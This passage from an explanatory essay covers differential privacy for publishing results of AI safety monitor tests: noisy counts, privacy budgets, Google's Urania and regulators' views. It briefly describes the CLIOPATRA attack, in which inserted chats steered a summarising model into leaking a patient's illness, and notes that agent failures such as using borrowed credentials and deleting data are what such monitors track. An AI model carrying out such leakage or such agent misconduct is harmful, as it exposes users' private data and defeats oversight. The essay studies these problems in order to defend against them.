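In the earlier example, the monitor caught 80 harmful runs, missed 20 and raised 1,000 false alarms. We treat these counts as known for now. Each trajectory belongs to only one of the three groups, so the company can add noise to each count at an ε of 1 and the total ε is still 1.

The table assumes that no user has more than 50 trajectories in the month and no organisation more than 5,000. The ranges show where the published figure would fall 95% of the time.

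| Unit protected | Standard deviation of the noise | Published misses (true count 20) | Published false alarms (true count 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1.4 | 17 to 23 | 997 to 1,003 |
| User | 71 | −130 to 170 | 850 to 1,150 |
| Organisation | 7,071 | About −15,000 to 15,000 | About −14,000 to 16,000 |

If the company protects single trajectories, the published recall will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true 80%, a smaller error than most labelling mistakes would cause.

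Protecting whole users makes recall useless. If the noise turned 80 caught into 120 and 20 missed into −40, the company would report a recall of 150%. The false alarm count would still be usable, since a standard deviation of 71 is about 7% of 1,000. Coverage would be usable even if the company protected whole organisations, because an error of 7,071 is less than 1% of a million trajectories.

Near and Darais warn that replacing negative counts with zero introduces bias, though it makes the results look less absurd. With user-level noise, the published number of misses would be negative about a third of the time. Changing those results to zero would raise the average published figure from 20 to about 37 and make the monitor look worse than it is.

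A better solution is to limit how many *harmful* runs each user can contribute. Harmful runs are rare, so few users will have more than two. If the company counts at most two per user, the standard deviation of the noise in the caught and missed counts falls from 71 to 2.8, and the published recall is usually within 5 percentage points of the true value. The company can publish the false alarm count separately, with its limit of 50 per user, using another ε of 1. The total ε per user is then 2, which seems to me reasonable for a usable recall figure.

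The company has to choose the limit before looking at the data, because a choice based on the data could reveal something about it. The limit can also distort the result. If one user's agent caused ten harmful runs and the monitor missed them all, the count would leave out eight of those misses. Testers could look for such cases privately before publication and report in general terms that the limit might matter, but that statement would reveal a little about the data that ε would not account for.

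### Noise on small samples

Testers rarely know the number of misses and often estimate it from a sample. Scaling up the sample count also scales up the noise added to it. In the earlier plan for sampling high-scoring trajectories more heavily, reviewers labelled 5,000 of the 978,920 low-scoring ones, so each miss found there counted almost 200 times. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 on the sample count would therefore have a standard deviation of about 280 misses in the estimate. Adjusting for sampling as OpenAI does would reduce that to about 50, still more than twice the true number of misses. OpenAI avoids this problem in Signals because its weights never exceed 1.5.

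The plan in which an AI judge reads every run and people check what it finds suits differential privacy much better, because it needs far less noise in the published result. Each miss counts once, so the noise on the plan's count of 18 misses would be only 1.4 at an ε of 1 per trajectory. However, the plan exposes more trajectories to a machine during the test.

Adding noise can also preserve information about small counts that the rules of a trusted research environment would hide. Of those 18 misses, 9 involved someone else's credentials, 5 deleted data and 4 leaked information. OpenSAFELY's rules would hide the last two figures. With differential privacy, the company could publish all three, each usually within 3 of the true count. Readers would learn that the monitor probably has all three weaknesses, though they couldn't be sure which was the most common.

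The testers would have to fix the categories in advance and publish a figure for every one, including those with no cases. Near and Darais explain that if the categories come from the data, the existence of a category can itself reveal information. A row labelled "deleted a veterinary clinic's bookings" would expose Ines's run no matter how much noise the company added to the count.

### Spending the privacy budget

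If a company answered the same question 100 times with new noise each time, anyone could average the answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, which is small enough to reveal the exact count. The company therefore has to set a total ε, called the privacy budget, and subtract from it each time it publishes something new from the same data. Ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each use up a budget of 1.

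This makes detailed reports less accurate. Suppose testers want 20 overlapping tables, such as recall by product, country and type of harm, and have a total ε of 1 for each trajectory. If they divide it equally, each table gets an ε of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of about 28. Recall would then be nearly as unreliable as it was with user-level protection. They would do better to publish three or four tables that answer the most important questions.

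Comparing monitors also uses more of the privacy budget. If a company tests an old and a new version on the same runs and publishes both recall figures, each figure uses some of the budget.

Publishing monthly reports weakens privacy more for users than for individual trajectories. Each trajectory happens in only one month, so one from March loses no privacy when the company publishes April's results. But a user may run her agent all year. Twelve monthly reports, each with an ε of 1 per user, give her a total ε of 12, and a reader might be able to infer something that her agent does every month. To limit her total to 1 for the year, the company would need to add 12 times as much noise to each report or publish only once.

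A company may reissue old data, as OpenAI does with each new version of Signals. Repeating the figures it has already published for 2024 uses no more of those messages' privacy budget, but publishing new figures for the same months with fresh noise would.

Near and Darais distinguish between publishing a fixed set of results and letting analysts ask questions as they go. Letting analysts ask questions is more convenient, but the system has to keep the original data available and refuse every question once the privacy budget runs out. Analysts may also find ways around the noise, such as writing a query that takes longer if a certain person is in the data. For a monitor test, a fixed list of tables is safer and usually sufficient, because the testers should decide what to measure before they start.

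The privacy budget covers only noisy results. If the company also publishes the exact number of flagged runs in a transparency report, the differential privacy in its monitor study does not protect that figure. In the example at the start of this section, publishing exact counts of 80 and then 79 would expose Ines even if a separate study had added noise to both months' counts.

### Urania

Counts can't describe a failure that nobody thought of, which is why researchers use summaries like those from Clio. Google's Urania is an attempt to produce such summaries with a formal guarantee. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe it, the system works as follows:

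1. As in Clio, a language model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private program finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
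5. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The last step is the main difference from Clio, whose model writes descriptions after reading summaries of individual conversations. In CLIOPATRA, attackers exploited this by inserting chats that caused the model to include a patient's illness in the description. In Urania, the model that writes the final description sees only keywords from the list, so a rare detail can't reach the description directly. The guarantee also doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private information.

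Liu and colleagues add up the ε used to find groups, measure their size and count keywords. In their main tests, they also used 1 to make the keyword list. The total was about 17 in their weakest setting and 5 in the setting they call "high privacy". Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, and say the effect of larger values is much less clear. By that standard, even Urania's strictest setting gives fairly weak protection.

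Differential privacy also removed a great deal of detail. Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and ran both systems on a public set of chats.

| Urania's setting | Total ε, including the keyword list | Topic overlap with the Clio-like system |
|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.72 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.46 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.27 |
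| High privacy | 5 | 0.08 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the weakest setting to 300 in the strictest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping program drops some kinds of conversation altogether, but they could not tell which.

An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the Clio-like system's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because another AI evaluation gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5. The judge may also have overlooked how poorly some of Urania's descriptions fit the conversations. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

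They also tested whether an attacker could tell from the descriptions that one sensitive health conversation was among 100 invented ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system. The attack was too simple to show much about either system. CLIOPATRA is a better test, and Urania resisted it better than Clio did, though one researcher, Peter Kairouz, worked on both Urania and CLIOPATRA.

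Urania protects each conversation separately, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem. Signals has the same weakness, which matters for Ines because she might run her agent every evening.

Another difficulty for monitor testers is that the keyword list in most of the tests had about 200 entries, chosen because they were common or representative, and "borrowed password" would probably not be among them. Testers could add failures they already know about without reducing privacy, provided they choose them without looking at the data. But they would then get only a noisy count of known failures, which they could get more easily from a simple table. Finding failures that nobody has listed still requires something like Clio, used inside the company or in a trusted research environment where the descriptions do not have to be safe to publish.

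### Judging a claim of differential privacy

NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, after making the draft's wording clearer and more precise. NIST notes that a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to compare. The draft arranges what to check in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top and the security of the original data near the bottom, because a failure lower down can make everything above it worthless.

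The table applies some of these checks to Signals and Urania.

| What to check | OpenAI Signals, version 1.0 | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One message | One conversation |
| ε | 2 | About 5 to 17 in the main tests |
| What the ε covers | All 24 sets of statistics | One set of descriptions and the keyword list |
| Who or what handles the original text | OpenAI's systems and AI classifiers | The models that summarise conversations and choose keywords |

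The two ε values are not directly comparable because their units differ. Signals' per-message guarantee would give a ten-message conversation a formal limit of 20, which is weaker than Urania's guarantee in any of these settings.

Someone judging a monitor report should also ask how the company generated the noise. Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested software over custom code, since even the way computers round numbers can undo the protection. A company reporting on its own monitor could also draw the noise ten times and publish the most favorable result, and readers would have no way to notice. The host of the research environment, or an approved program in an enclave, should therefore draw the noise once.

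The report should state the size of the noise and give a range for recall that accounts for it. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, asked 15 people with data science experience to work with Wikipedia page counts that had been rounded or given differentially private noise. The participants could use simple error figures but struggled to combine the uncertainty from several noisy counts. A range for recall requires combining uncertainty in this way, because recall depends on the counts of both caught and missed runs. Several participants also wrongly assumed that the more useful data must be less private.

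Triedman and colleagues also mention Facebook's dataset for Social Science One, which had differentially private noise. Its users struggled to work out how the noise affected their analyses, and they could not check whether the data was complete. As described earlier, some records were missing, and even perfectly calibrated noise can't correct for that.

There is no agreed value of ε for publishing these results. OpenDP, which builds differential privacy tools, hosts a public registry of real uses because there are few recommendations on how to deploy differential privacy. A company planning a monitor report could look there for comparable cases and add its own settings afterwards.

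### Do regulators treat the results as anonymous?

Regulators accept that differentially private results can be anonymous, but none of the main European or British guidance automatically treats them as anonymous. NIST's guidelines concern the strength of the protection and don't determine what counts as personal data under the GDPR.

In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EU's data protection authorities reasoned that differentially private results remain personal data if the company keeps the original records, because it can still identify people in the results. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, however, accepts in its guidance on privacy technologies that differential privacy can make information anonymous if there is enough noise, although the original records remain personal data. Neither document specifies how low ε would need to be.

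The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in the SRB case makes the strict view less of an obstacle, because a table of noisy counts may now be anonymous for its readers even though the company could trace it back to individual runs. The European Data Protection Board has planned new guidelines on anonymisation, so testers should check whether they have replaced the 2014 opinion.

I think a regulator would be unlikely to object to a company publishing a table of three noisy counts from a million trajectories, even at an ε of 1 per trajectory. A report with hundreds of small groups and a total ε of 17 would be much harder to defend. In either case, the company needs a legal basis for reading and labelling the trajectories, because it does that before it adds any noise.
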